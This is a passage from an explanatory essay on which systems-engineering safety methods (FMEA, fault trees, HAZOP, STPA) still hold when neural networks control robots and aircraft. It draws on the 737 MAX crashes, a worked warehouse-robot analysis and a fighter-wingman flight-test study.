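# Safety cases for AI in robots and infrastructure: which methods of systems engineering still hold

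## Why systems engineers treat software and physical systems together

A company that wants a driverless robot to carry shelves around a busy warehouse first has to show that the robot is safe. In many industries engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The methods behind such arguments were developed for machines whose parts engineers had designed and could describe. Engineers listed the ways each part could break and traced what would happen next. If a neural network steers the robot, its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote, and nobody can list the ways it may go wrong. It might classify a worker in a silver jacket as a reflection, or speed up at a doorway for reasons no one can reconstruct afterwards. The company then needs to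 know how much of the usual safety case it can keep.

Like cars, aircraft and power plants, the robot is a cyber-physical system, in which computers sense and control physical processes. Systems engineers, who design such systems as wholes, have long held that nobody can assure software separately from the physical system it runs in. They held this view before neural networks controlled such systems, and whether it helps with the robot depends on exactly what the claim means.

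### Hazards, failures and safety cases

Safety engineers distinguish hazards from failures. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that leads to harm under some worst-case conditions. A robot moving too fast to stop short of the worker in front of it is in a hazardous state, even if the worker happens to step aside. A *failure* occurs when a component or system stops doing its job, and a *failure mode* is one distinct way in which a component can fail. For example, a brake may jam on, jam off or grip too weakly. Either a failure or a hazard can occur without the other. A network that halts the robot in front of a shadow has failed, usually without creating a hazard. A hazard can also arise while every component does what its designers specified.

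*Random failures* come from wear or breakage. Engineers can measure how often a type of bearing fails, because thousands of copies exist, and use that rate in calculations. *Systematic failures* come from a mistake in design or specification. Every copy has the mistake and will fail whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. So are those of a trained network, although the mistake may be in the training data rather than the code. A second copy of the network is therefore a poor backup, since if one copy misjudges a silver jacket, the other will too. *A Rationale and Framework for Integrating Systems Engineering and Software Engineering* (Turner, Pyster and Pennotti, 2009), which drew on interviews with nine defence acquisition programmes, records one complaint that engineers calculate hardware reliability to many decimal places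 while software reliability "is not understood and so ignored".

Any safety claim is limited to the system's *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which it is designed to operate. For a car, these include road types, weather and speeds; for the robot, they might be dry floors, indoor lighting and no visitors. Evidence gathered under those conditions may not apply in a warehouse with skylights and a wet loading bay.

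Britain gave the safety case its legal form. After a reactor at Windscale caught fire in 1957, Parliament required operators of commercial nuclear plants to obtain a licence by satisfying inspectors that the plant was safe. Regulations of 1984 put a similar duty on major chemical sites. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit a safety case for each offshore installation, and this became law in 1992. Operators now had to find their own hazards and argue that they had them under control, whereas previously inspectors had just checked platforms against a list of rules. Railways and the armed forces adopted safety cases in the 1990s. In the same decade, researchers at the University of York devised a notation for drawing a safety argument as a tree of claims with evidence at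 its ends. Since 2011 the main international standard for electronics in cars has also required a safety case.

A safety case can also be worthless. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe and had treated the work as paperwork. A safety case's value depends on whether the analyses inside it hold, which for the robot means examining each method separately.

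### Where the claim of intertwining comes from

Software engineering and systems engineering are "not just allied disciplines, they are intimately intertwined", according to *Systems Engineering and Other Disciplines*, an article in the online Guide to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK). The article credits a 1994 paper by the software engineer Barry Boehm, but the wording may not be his, since an early draft of the guide, reproduced in *Teaching Software Engineering to Undergraduate System Engineering Students* (2011), has "intimately entangled" in the same place. Gibson's summary in *Software and Systems Engineering Integration* makes the 1994 paper sound closer to a complaint that the two disciplines remained badly integrated even though software had become central to modern systems. Gibson also mentions a 1975 warning in which Boehm suggested that software engineers did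 themselves no good by adopting the reliability techniques of systems engineering. That makes sense if the techniques rely on rates of wear, because software does not wear out.

SEBoK gives three reasons for treating software and physical systems together, none of them about safety: software now provides most of the functions of commercial and government systems, it sets competing products apart, and it is often the "glue" between complex parts. Turner and colleagues write that software in early machines did small jobs deep inside the hardware, so engineers could reasonably treat it as one more component. Designers of information systems instead used layers to insulate their programs from the hardware. Neither approach suits the anti-skid function of a modern car, where steering, brakes, throttle and suspension act together without the driver, and where safety depends on both hardware and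 software. When Turner, Pyster and Pennotti's ideas came before an industry board in 2008, several systems engineers disagreed, saying that software was just another specialty for the chief systems engineer to integrate.

The fullest statement of why systems engineers treat software and physical systems together came out of a workshop in Hoboken, New Jersey, in June 2014. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) co-sponsored the workshop, and 29 people from universities, government and industry took part (INCOSE, *Report of the Workshop on The Relationship between Systems Engineering and Software*, 2014). Pyster, Adcock and colleagues turned the discussions into a paper, *Exploring the Relationship between Systems Engineering and Software Engineering* (2015). They write that software is "not merely part of the system" and that it often shapes the system's architecture, drives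 much of the complexity and "strains its verification".

Pyster and colleagues give a partly historical explanation. Systems engineers learned their trade on physical systems such as bridges and older vehicles, where software was a minor part. Software engineers did their own systems engineering for databases and operating systems. Cyber-physical systems are novel and risky in both their software and their physical parts, and Pyster and colleagues think neither profession is equipped to handle them alone. They add that engineers lack methods for predicting how even a small change in software will alter the behaviour of the whole system. These are the judgements of experienced people, who gave reasons and examples but no measurements.

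### Two readings of the claim

On one reading, the claim is about what safety is a property of. Safety belongs to the whole system, so engineers should judge software by its effects there. A command to drive at full speed is harmless in a toy and may be lethal in a forklift truck, and no inspection of the program alone will reveal the difference. This reading is good news for the company with the robot. If what matters is which commands reach the wheels and what the wheels then do among people, engineers can study both without opening the network. Much of the old safety case could then stay in place. A safety case *inherits* a method, in the sense used from here on, if the method's result stays valid with an AI component in the system, perhaps with an added premise. (An AI component is a part whose behaviour came from training on data, and not from rules that engineers wrote out.)

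The other reading is that software shapes a system's architecture so deeply that engineers cannot treat it as a separate component. Hilburn, Fairley and Squires write in *Software Engineering in the Systems Engineering Life Cycle*, another SEBoK article, that in cyber-physical systems there is "no clear distinction between software elements and the whole system solution". For example, a robot might use a single network to read the cameras, choose the route and decide when to brake. Suppose its designers have also removed the fences between robots and workers because the network seemed to make them unnecessary, and the emergency stop relies on the same cameras. An engineer then cannot argue that the robot will stop in time whatever the network does, because every remaining way to stop it depends on the network or on what the cameras detect. Each round of retraining may also change the route,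 the braking and the emergency stop together.

The second reading goes further than its sources. Hilburn and colleagues conclude that it is hard to divide the work on such systems between two professions. That conclusion is about teams and schedules, so it does not show that engineers cannot build a boundary into a machine. The layered information systems that Turner, Pyster and Pennotti describe deliberately included one. Whether an AI component sits inside a boundary is better settled by checking each design. This is harder than it sounds, as the best-known software accidents of recent years show.

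### The Boeing 737 MAX

Engineers wrote every rule in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, which contained no AI. This makes it a clear test of how much correct software can contribute to a safety case.

The US National Transportation Safety Board gives the background in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing countered this partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). During manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down whenever the reading from one angle-of-attack sensor passed a threshold. If the pilots trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS gave another nose-down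 command five seconds later.

On 29 October 2018 the left sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. Late in the flight the stabiliser moved nose-down automatically more than 20 times in six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed after its two sensor readings diverged by 59 degrees, and 157 people died. The US regulator, the FAA (2020), later explained that each automatic command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it already stood, so repeated commands added up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up with the elevator alone.

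Software that meets its requirements can still make an aircraft unsafe. Appicharla (2023), in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*, quotes the safety specialists Daniels and Tudor, who wrote that MCAS "implemented its requirements correctly" and that the requirements themselves produced full nose-down trim after a sensor failure. In an exchange reproduced in Ladkin (2020), *Correctness by Construction*, Daniels added that the engineers seem to have considered only a single activation of MCAS, never a series. However, the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* has a section headed "MCAS Did Not Meet Its Own Design Requirements". Both statements can be true if the committee meant Boeing's aims for the function as a whole and Daniels meant the detailed requirements that the programmers received. Appicharla also objects, fairly, that blaming the requirements leaves out the decisions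 by managers and organisations that let bad requirements through.

So far the accidents support the first reading. The hazard came from how the aircraft, sensor, software and crew behaved together, and testing the program against its detailed requirements would not have exposed it. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), JATR, an international panel of aviation authorities, similarly found that the certification rules for modified aircraft dealt well with separate changes but badly with how changes combine. The panel recommended assessing every change at the level of the whole aircraft.

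To assess how dangerous an unwanted activation of MCAS would be, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved by itself. According to the NTSB, the engineers did not simulate a faulty sensor because they were interested in the pilots' response whatever the cause. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor reading that activated MCAS also fed other systems. It set off a false stall warning, which shook the control column, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to identify the stabiliser problem amid these warnings, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

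Boeing relied on that assumption when it rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Hampton and Daniels (2021), in *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?*, explain that this rating set a target of at most one such failure per 100,000 flight hours, which a single device can usually meet, and did not require a detailed study of what each component failure would do. Boeing later raised the limit on a single MCAS movement at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the rating did not change. Hampton and Daniels write that no further hazard testing in the simulator followed, whereas the NTSB reports that pilots did re-evaluate the hazards in one.

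### What a method must know about the component

Two of the repairs to MCAS show the difference between methods that an AI safety case can reuse and methods that it cannot. The new software compares the readings of both angle-of-attack sensors and, according to Hampton and Daniels, switches MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This protects against a failure that engineers had identified, a wrong reading from a single sensor. If both sensors were wrong by the same amount, the comparison would not detect the error.

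The other repair limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so that the pilots always have enough elevator control to fly the aircraft. The argument for this repair depends on facts about the aircraft, such as how much elevator movement a pilot needs at a given speed, rather than on why MCAS gave the command. It would still hold if a neural network replaced MCAS, as long as the network could not change the limit or move the stabiliser in any other way.

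This suggests testing every method in a safety case by asking which facts about the component its result depends on. Failure modes and effects analysis, a standard technique, starts from each possible failure of a component and works up to the consequences. It needs a list of failure modes, and nobody has one for the robot's network. Fault tree analysis starts from the unwanted event and works down to its causes. The upper part of the tree, about wheels, brakes and people, still holds when the network is added, but the branch that ends in "network gives wrong command" has no causes listed below it and no failure rate. STPA, a hazard analysis that starts from unsafe commands, is an attempt to do without the list of failure modes. A mechanical speed limiter on the robot requires no information about the network, and neither do some guards, which are separate components that override the network's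 commands when necessary. Other methods need a single fact, such as how often the network misses a person within the operational design domain. A safety case can keep such a method by adding that fact as a premise, but someone then has to find evidence for it.

This premise is easy to overlook. Boeing's simulator trials relied on the cause of the stabiliser's movement having no other effect in the cockpit, but the faulty sensor had several. The premise was easy to miss because the trials did not seem to depend on the cause at all. Similarly, the company could test its robot's speed limiter with every possible speed command and find that it passes. But if the network also controls the warning light that signals workers to step back, the tests would cover only one of the two ways the network can endanger workers.

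## Hazard analysis without a list of failure modes

The warning light is easy to miss because it has nothing to do with the wheels. To find such causes of harm before anyone is injured, the company needs a hazard analysis, a systematic search for a system's hazards and their possible causes. Engineers have several established methods, but each requires them to list something first, and they cannot write some of those lists for a neural network.

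### What each method requires engineers to list

A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) requires a list of the failure modes of every part. As Abdulkhaleq and Wagner explain in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), engineers rate each one for severity, likelihood and the chance of detecting it, and combine the ratings into a risk priority number. On the usual ten-point scales, a brake that grips too weakly might get 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection. The team uses the product, 96, to decide how urgently to deal with it. For the robot's network, one row might read "mistakes a silver jacket for a reflection". Engineers can write that row only if somebody thinks of the failure, and they cannot know how many other rows are missing.

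Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Engineers start with an unwanted event, connect its causes with AND and OR gates, and break those causes down into basic events that they do not split further. A minimal cut set is a group of basic events that together produce the unwanted event, but would not if any one of them were removed. If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of their probabilities, and the sum over all minimal cut sets is an upper bound on the probability of the unwanted event.

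Suppose the robot hits a worker only if the network wrongly drives it forward (probability *p* per encounter) and a separate emergency stop also fails (probability *q*). The fault tree then has one cut set, with probability *pq*. If *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *q* is 1 in 10,000, the result is 1 in 10 million. Nobody knows *p* for the network, but engineers can assume the worst and set it to 1, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000, a thousand times weaker. This bound holds only if *q* is the emergency stop's failure rate in the situations where the network errs. If both rely on the same cameras, that rate could be close to 1.

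Chemical engineers devised the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. A team takes each quantity in the design, such as the flow through a pipe, and applies guidewords to it to generate deviations from what the designers intended, such as no flow, more flow, less flow or reverse flow. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation. For the robot, the team could write "more speed" or "no stop" without knowing anything about the network, but it would get stuck looking for the causes. HAZOP also has a limitation unrelated to AI, because it compares behaviour with the designers' intentions, which may themselves be dangerous. For example, MCAS moved the Boeing 737 MAX's stabiliser just as its detailed requirements specified.

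In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, then work out when each command would lead to a hazard. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed the method since 2004. Its standard guide, *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), treats accidents as failures to keep a system's behaviour within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken.

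### Random failures and mistakes in design

Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA and fault trees do not suit AI because both assume random failures. Software failures are systematic, so counting them as if they were random is infeasible and distracts from the design mistakes behind them. Khlaaf thinks the problem is worse for AI components because they are larger, more complex and less predictable than ordinary programs.

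As Khlaaf acknowledges, ordinary software had this problem long before AI. The software industry gave up on measuring failure rates and instead controlled how people write programs. Standards require more rigorous specification, review and testing when a failure would be more dangerous. This approach does not work as well for the robot, because the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. A company could review every line of its training code and still not know how the robot will respond to a silver jacket.

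Khlaaf's argument is strongest against the numbers in these methods. It is weaker against an FMEA used only to think systematically about what could go wrong, since a table can include design mistakes without giving their rates. Khlaaf's own framework also lacks a way to get a number it needs, because it scores each hazard by severity and likelihood but leaves the method of finding the likelihood to future work. Khlaaf recommends that engineers add techniques such as STPA or safety cases to study how parts interact.

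Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that meet their requirements interact in ways nobody foresaw. They count the 737 MAX crashes as system failures, but add that current AI components are unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure. A suitable method for the robot therefore has to cover both errors by the network and design flaws in the surrounding system that cause harm even when the network works as required.

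### STPA on the warehouse robot

An STPA begins with losses, meaning anything that the people with a stake in the system are unwilling to accept. For the warehouse these might be injury or death, damage to goods or equipment, and an interruption of deliveries. The engineers then list the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- H1: the robot or its load is moving towards a person and cannot stop short of them.
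- H2: the robot is moving in a walkway reserved for people.
- H3: the robot's load is tipping or falling.
- H4: the robot is standing across an escape route.

None of these hazards refers to the network, the cameras or the brakes. Leveson and Thomas insist on leaving out causes such as "brake failure", warning that engineers who name causes at this stage will overlook less obvious ones later. They also advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe", which hides the condition that engineers need to specify. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. H2, for example, becomes the rule that the robot must stay out of walkways while it is moving.

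The engineers next draw the control structure. At the top, a shift supervisor gives jobs to the fleet software, which sends a destination to the robot's network. The network issues three commands to the motors and brakes: set speed, steer and stop. Cameras and wheel sensors send information back up. The diagram shows the network as a single box with arrows going in and out, and the engineers need to know what each arrow carries but not what happens inside the box. *STPA Guide*, which Berger wrote for the Finnish research centre VTT, works through the same steps for a similar machine, an autonomous work vehicle.

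The engineers can now look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context because they are given, withheld, mistimed or held for the wrong duration. The table below gives one example for each of the twelve combinations of the three commands and these four ways of being unsafe, with the network as the subject of every entry.

| Command | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Held for the wrong duration |
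|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set speed | Orders no slower speed before a blind corner (H1) | Orders 2 metres per second with a person 1 metre ahead (H1) | Orders a slower speed only after the robot has entered a crossing (H1) | Keeps up aisle speed after the robot has reached the packing area (H1) |
| Steer | Makes no correction as the robot drifts into a walkway (H2) | Orders a sharp turn at full speed with a tall shelf on board (H3) | Begins a turn before the rear of the shelf has passed a worker at the corner (H1) | Holds a turn for too long and swings the robot into a walkway (H2) |
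| Stop | Orders no stop with a person in the robot's path (H1) | Orders a stop in front of a fire exit during an evacuation (H4) | Orders a stop when the robot is already too close to halt in time (H1) | Releases the stop while a worker is kneeling in front of the robot (H1) |

Whether a command is unsafe depends on its context. Stopping is usually the safest thing a robot can do, but not in front of a fire exit during an evacuation. Leveson and Thomas say the context should describe the actual state of the world, not the controller's estimate of it. An entry such as "orders 2 metres per second because it has mistaken a person for a reflection" would be wrong at this stage because it mixes an unsafe command with a guess about its cause. The engineers also fill in a cell when a safeguard already covers that case, because the safeguard might not work.

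In some contexts, deciding whether a command is unsafe requires a calculation. A robot travelling at speed *v*, with a delay *t* before the brakes act and a braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. Suppose the delay is a quarter of a second and the brakes slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. At 2 metres per second, the robot needs 1.5 metres to stop, so commanding that speed is unsafe when someone is standing 1 metre ahead. At 1 metre per second, it needs only half a metre.

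Each entry in the table can be reversed to give a constraint on the controller. For example, the network must not command a speed at which the robot's stopping distance exceeds the distance to the nearest person in its path. If that person is 1 metre away, the limit is a little over 1.5 metres per second. The braking figures come from tests of the robot, but the distance to the person has to come from a sensor, which causes problems later in the analysis.

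The last step is to write loss scenarios, which are accounts of how an unsafe control action could come about or how a safe one could fail to take effect. Beginners often get stuck here, according to Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, a training presentation by the handbook's co-author. His remedy is to sort scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop things go wrong. Applied to the robot that travels at 2 metres per second with a person 1 metre ahead, the classes are:

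- Controller: the cameras clearly show the person, and the network orders that speed anyway.
- Feedback: the person is there but the cameras do not show them, perhaps because of dust on a lens.
- Control path: the network orders a slower speed, but the motors receive an old command that was delayed on the way.
- Controlled process: the motors receive the right command, but the loaded robot runs away down a ramp.

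Only scenarios in the controller class require anyone to explain the network's behaviour. Engineers can investigate lenses, delayed messages and ramps as they always have.

### Listing hazards without listing causes

The argument for using STPA with an AI component is that engineers can list hazards and unsafe commands without listing every cause. The warehouse robot's hazards depend on its weight, speed and load and on the people around it. Its unsafe commands depend on those facts and on which commands the motors accept, so replacing the network with a different one, or with a hand-written program, changes neither list. The causes of unsafe commands may change with every round of training, and nobody can write them all down. But engineers can often enforce a constraint without knowing why the network might violate it. A speed limiter works the same way whether the network has misread a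 jacket, received a corrupted image or learned an unsafe behavior.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander shows how this works with ordinary software. It probably crashed in 1999 because its computer shut down the descent engines too early, even though the sensors, legs and software had all behaved as specified. When the legs unfolded, they vibrated, and sensors in the footpads sent a brief signal that the computer registered as a landing. Leveson and Thomas put the lander about 40 metres above the surface when the engines shut down, and it hit the ground at about 80 kilometres per hour.

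An engineer looking for broken parts could have calculated that several footpad sensors were extremely unlikely to fail together, but that figure would have been irrelevant. An engineer using STPA would write "the computer shuts down the engines while the lander is in the air" and look for ways to prevent it. Thomas suggests a software interlock, or a mechanical one that blocks the shutdown until the lander has physically touched down. The mechanical interlock would have worked even if nobody had anticipated the vibration. His version of STPA puts this search for broad solutions before the detailed search for causes, so a team can have a remedy before it has explained the fault. The lander is an easy example because everyone now knows which command to worry about.

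Bloomfield and Rushby similarly conclude that engineers can anticipate the hazards of an AI system with a specific function by considering that function and where the system will operate. They mainly have in mind systems without moving parts, such as those that advise doctors or assess loan applications, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a robot that only moves shelves. They do not extend it to general-purpose AI, which has too many possible functions and places of use to go through. The list of commands has the same problem when a general-purpose model runs the robot.

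The argument depends on every route by which the network can affect the world appearing as an arrow in the control structure. If the network also controls the warning light, the table needs a fourth row and has sixteen cells. A team that forgets the light can fill in the other twelve correctly and still miss a way for the robot to kill someone. Engineers have to check that no route is missing, which they can do by tracing wires and software connections, without studying the network itself. A safety case can therefore use STPA's first three steps, with the added premise that the control structure shows all of the network's outputs.

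### Can a finished table be complete?

Leveson and Thomas call the four ways for a command to be unsafe "provably complete". The claim is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command that it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. They count a wrong amount or direction as a way for a command to be wrong in itself. But each cell of the table can hold any number of entries, one for every context in which the command would be dangerous. In a warehouse, these contexts could include workers on ladders, workers in costume, spilled oil and sunlight through a skylight. Filling all twelve cells therefore doesn't show that the team has found every dangerous context.

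Engineers can remove much of this variety by describing contexts only by the facts that determine whether a hazard follows. The robot's stopping distance is the same whether the worker 1 metre ahead wears a silver jacket or a costume. Clothing may be part of the cause of the network's error, but the entry "person within stopping distance" already covers every kind of clothing. Suppose the team settles on four yes-or-no facts: whether a person is within stopping distance, whether the load is tall, whether the robot is beside a walkway and whether the fire alarm is sounding. These give 16 contexts, or 192 combinations with the twelve cells, and a team can work through all of them.

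The team may still leave out a fact that matters. Oil on the floor lengthens the stopping distance, and adding it as a fifth fact doubles the number of combinations to 384. Boeing's engineers seem to have left out such a fact when they considered a single activation of MCAS but never a series. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas do include previous actions among the contexts that a team should consider, but a team may still overlook them.

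The reply succeeds only in part, because a completed table cannot prove that the team has found every hazard. The safety case should therefore state as a premise that the chosen facts are the ones that matter. A safety case for a robot running a hand-written program needs the same premise. The premise matters more with an AI component, which may issue commands in situations where no programmer would have thought to, so engineers cannot skip a combination by assuming that the controller would never produce it. However, they can test the premise on the robot itself, for instance by measuring how far it slides on a wet floor with different loads.

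### The causes return in the last step

Loss scenarios pose a more serious difficulty, because to complete one in the controller class, engineers have to explain why the controller would issue the unsafe command. Thomas suggests that they ask the people who know the system. On one real project, the experts came up with several explanations in under fifteen minutes, including that the designers had set the controller to fall back on a default and ignore other information. The robot's developers could describe the training data and the network's architecture, but they might have no comparable explanation for why the robot speeds up at a doorway. Leveson and Thomas write of a related problem that engineers cannot prevent inadequate feedback without understanding the reasons for it. If they are right, STPA still needs a list of causes, but at a later stage of the analysis.

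Some researchers have tried to supply part of the list. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts about AI for each part of the control loop: the rules by which the controller chooses commands, its model of the process it controls, the sensors, the actuators and the process itself. The prompts help a team think of causes it would otherwise miss, but they do not show that the team has thought of all of them. They also cover only a simple type of control system during normal operation. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to controllers trained by trial and error, on the premise that engineers have to reinterpret its steps for such controllers.

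Engineers do not always need to explain why the network would give an unsafe command. In the entry where it orders 2 metres per second with a person 1 metre ahead, if a separate device can measure the distance and cap the speed, that one remedy covers every scenario in the controller class, known or unknown. Leveson and Thomas's remark about feedback then applies to the device's own sensor, which engineers may understand far better than the network.

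How far this reply holds depends on the cell. Blocking a dangerous command is comparatively easy. But when the network fails to give a necessary command, some other part of the robot has to recognise the situation and act, which for the missing stop means detecting the person. If only the network can detect the person, no outside device can enforce the constraint, and the safety case depends on the network after all. The unknown causes of its failures, or at least their combined frequency, then matter again. The company also has a commercial reason to investigate causes even where it isn't needed for safety, because a robot whose network needs constant correction will become useless long before it becomes dangerous.

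### What "perception is wrong" explains

Many loss scenarios for an AI component end with a phrase such as "perception is wrong" or "the network fails to detect the person". Critics can fairly object that such phrases identify a gap without explaining it. The lander's scenario included a mechanism, in which the legs vibrated when they unfolded and the vibration produced a signal. Engineers could use this mechanism to predict when the fault would recur, reproduce it on a test stand and check that a software change had removed it. They can't do this with "perception is wrong", nor can they tell from it whether the robot will miss one worker in ten or one in a million, or whether the next round of training will raise or lower that rate.

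Such an entry is useful as a record of what the company does not know, but a safety case that treated it as a finished scenario would repeat the failing that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod's paperwork. The entry identifies a quantity to measure, the rate at which the network misses people within the operational design domain. It also shows designers where another source of information would help, such as a bumper switch or a laser scanner that does not depend on the cameras. Adding such feedback is one of the remedies Thomas lists for broad scenarios, before any detailed study of causes.

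Designers can also make the entry more informative by their choice of architecture. If one network turns camera images directly into speed commands and the robot drives at a clearly visible person, investigators cannot easily tell whether it failed to detect the person or detected them and drove on. If a separate perception component has to report "person, 1 metre ahead" before another component chooses the speed, investigators can find the answer in the perception component's log. The cause of a missed detection stays unknown, but the company learns which component to work on. Bloomfield and Rushby list assurance for AI-based perception as a research problem separate from developing new methods of hazard analysis. This division seems right, because no method of hazard analysis can supply the missing evidence about perception.

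### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas write in their handbook that in every comparison with fault trees, HAZOP and related methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found and many more, often involving software. They say it also took much less time and money. Leveson created STPA, and both of them teach it. The handbook gives no figures for these comparisons and refers readers to presentations at MIT workshops.

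Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, at the University of Stuttgart, compared the three methods in a controlled experiment. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven and gave them three systems to analyse: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system, and each system was analysed with all three methods. The groups had two hours per system to list safety requirements for the software. The averages were as follows.

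| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

STPA scored highest on both measures of output but took the longest, which contradicts the handbook's claim about cost, at least for beginners. Its time of 116 minutes was close to the two-hour limit, so some STPA groups may have run out of time. STPA produced 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA, but only about 10 per cent more per minute.

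The first column shows each method's share of all the requirements that the three methods produced. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this recall, which normally means the proportion of the correct answers that someone has found. The column is less informative than that name suggests, because a group could raise its score by writing down trivial requirements. The three averages also add up to exactly 1, so either no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which seems unlikely for a train door, or the count included duplicates.

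The second column counts distinct types of requirement, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs, so padding does not inflate it. But the types came partly from Leveson's own book, which may have favoured STPA. All these averages come from just nine group reports, three for each method, by students who mostly had little experience of safety analysis.

Other comparisons disagree with one another. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to one forward collision-avoidance system for cars and concluded that they delivered similar results. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* compared STPA with functional hazard analysis, which starts from the loss or malfunction of each function, and favoured STPA for systems made up of several software-intensive parts. Thomas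 lists fourteen evaluations of his four-class procedure and reports that each found critical scenarios that earlier work had missed. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a second analysis with almost any method would probably find something new. He also concedes that the procedure takes longer to teach.

Sulaman and colleagues' result is less surprising given that engineers can carry out an FMEA on the network's outputs without examining its internal parts. The failure modes are then "orders too high a speed", "fails to order a stop" and so on, and the finished table looks much like the one for STPA. A HAZOP team that applied "more", "no" and "late" to the same three commands would also fill many of the same cells. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) mentions a version of HAZOP with a hierarchical structure for systems with learned parts, but describes STPA as arguably more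 effective for them. The overlap between the methods suggests that the company gains most from listing commands rather than faults inside the network, whichever method it uses. STPA then adds the control structure, which makes it harder to forget the warning light, and the habit of questioning a command even when every part works.

The expert time this analysis takes may limit how many companies do it. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, write that STPA's demands on time and expertise deter developers outside traditional safety-critical industries. They had a large language model draft much of an STPA for a simple application that recommends hiking trails, and treated the application's own AI model as an unreliable component. Within minutes and for less than two dollars, the language model produced 1,159 hazards from 145 possible losses,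 which the team merged into 50 under human supervision. The list is still at least five times as long as Leveson and Thomas advise, and it includes items such as the lack of a central dashboard. Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for three of the 50. They did not test whether the list had missed anything important, and for a robot that could crush someone, the company would need people who know the warehouse to check for omissions.

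## Trials of hazard analysis on neural network controllers

Engineers have used STPA on systems with learned parts for years. By 2023, it was still unclear how well the adapted versions of the method worked or how widely they applied, so *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, by Qi, Dong and colleagues, surveyed 31 papers and then proposed its own version, DeepSTPA. Reports on two other trials, on a fighter aircraft in 2022 and a small drone in 2026, give enough detail to follow the method step by step. The aircraft team barely changed STPA, while the drone team replaced two of its steps.

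### A neural network as wingman

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network*, analysed a flight test before anyone had built the system for it. In the test, called Have Leash, a neural network would fly a wingman aircraft towards a human-piloted lead aircraft and then hold formation with it. The network would be trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries commands in simulation and receives a numerical reward for good results.

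A guard would check the network's commands against a minimum distance from the lead aircraft and a geofence, the boundary of the permitted airspace. It would pass on safe commands and replace unsafe ones with the nearest safe command. If the aircraft still exceeded limits on speed, angle of attack or similar quantities, an envelope monitor would hand control to a safety pilot on board, who could also take over at any time. The operational design domain was limited to planned manoeuvres in daylight and clear weather, away from other traffic.

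The analysis began with five kinds of loss and six hazards. Four of the hazards are physical: the aircraft gets too close to another aircraft or the ground, goes out of control, leaves its airspace, or manoeuvres hard enough to hurt the pilot or damage the structure. The other two are failing to keep the test data and failing to carry out the planned operations. None of the six refers to the neural network. Hobbs and colleagues based the first three hazards on earlier analyses of formation flying, including one from 2015 for a wingman whose controller used traditional control theory. Replacing a conventional controller with a learned one therefore changed little in this part of the analysis.

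The team drew the network as one box that sends pitch, roll, speed and yaw commands to the guard. The diagram shows 17 signals inside the wingman aircraft, several of which the team added only after the analysis showed that people or recorders needed the information. They also noticed that a test engineer could switch the system on when the aircraft was already too close to the geofence to turn away in time, so they decided to check the starting position before the guard receives its settings. Faults like these could have caused an accident even though they have nothing to do with learning.

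For the network's own output, the analysis was short:

| Problem with the network's output | Explanation given | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| It sends a dangerous command | Its training ignored safety constraints | Penalise violations during training, or train with the guard in place |
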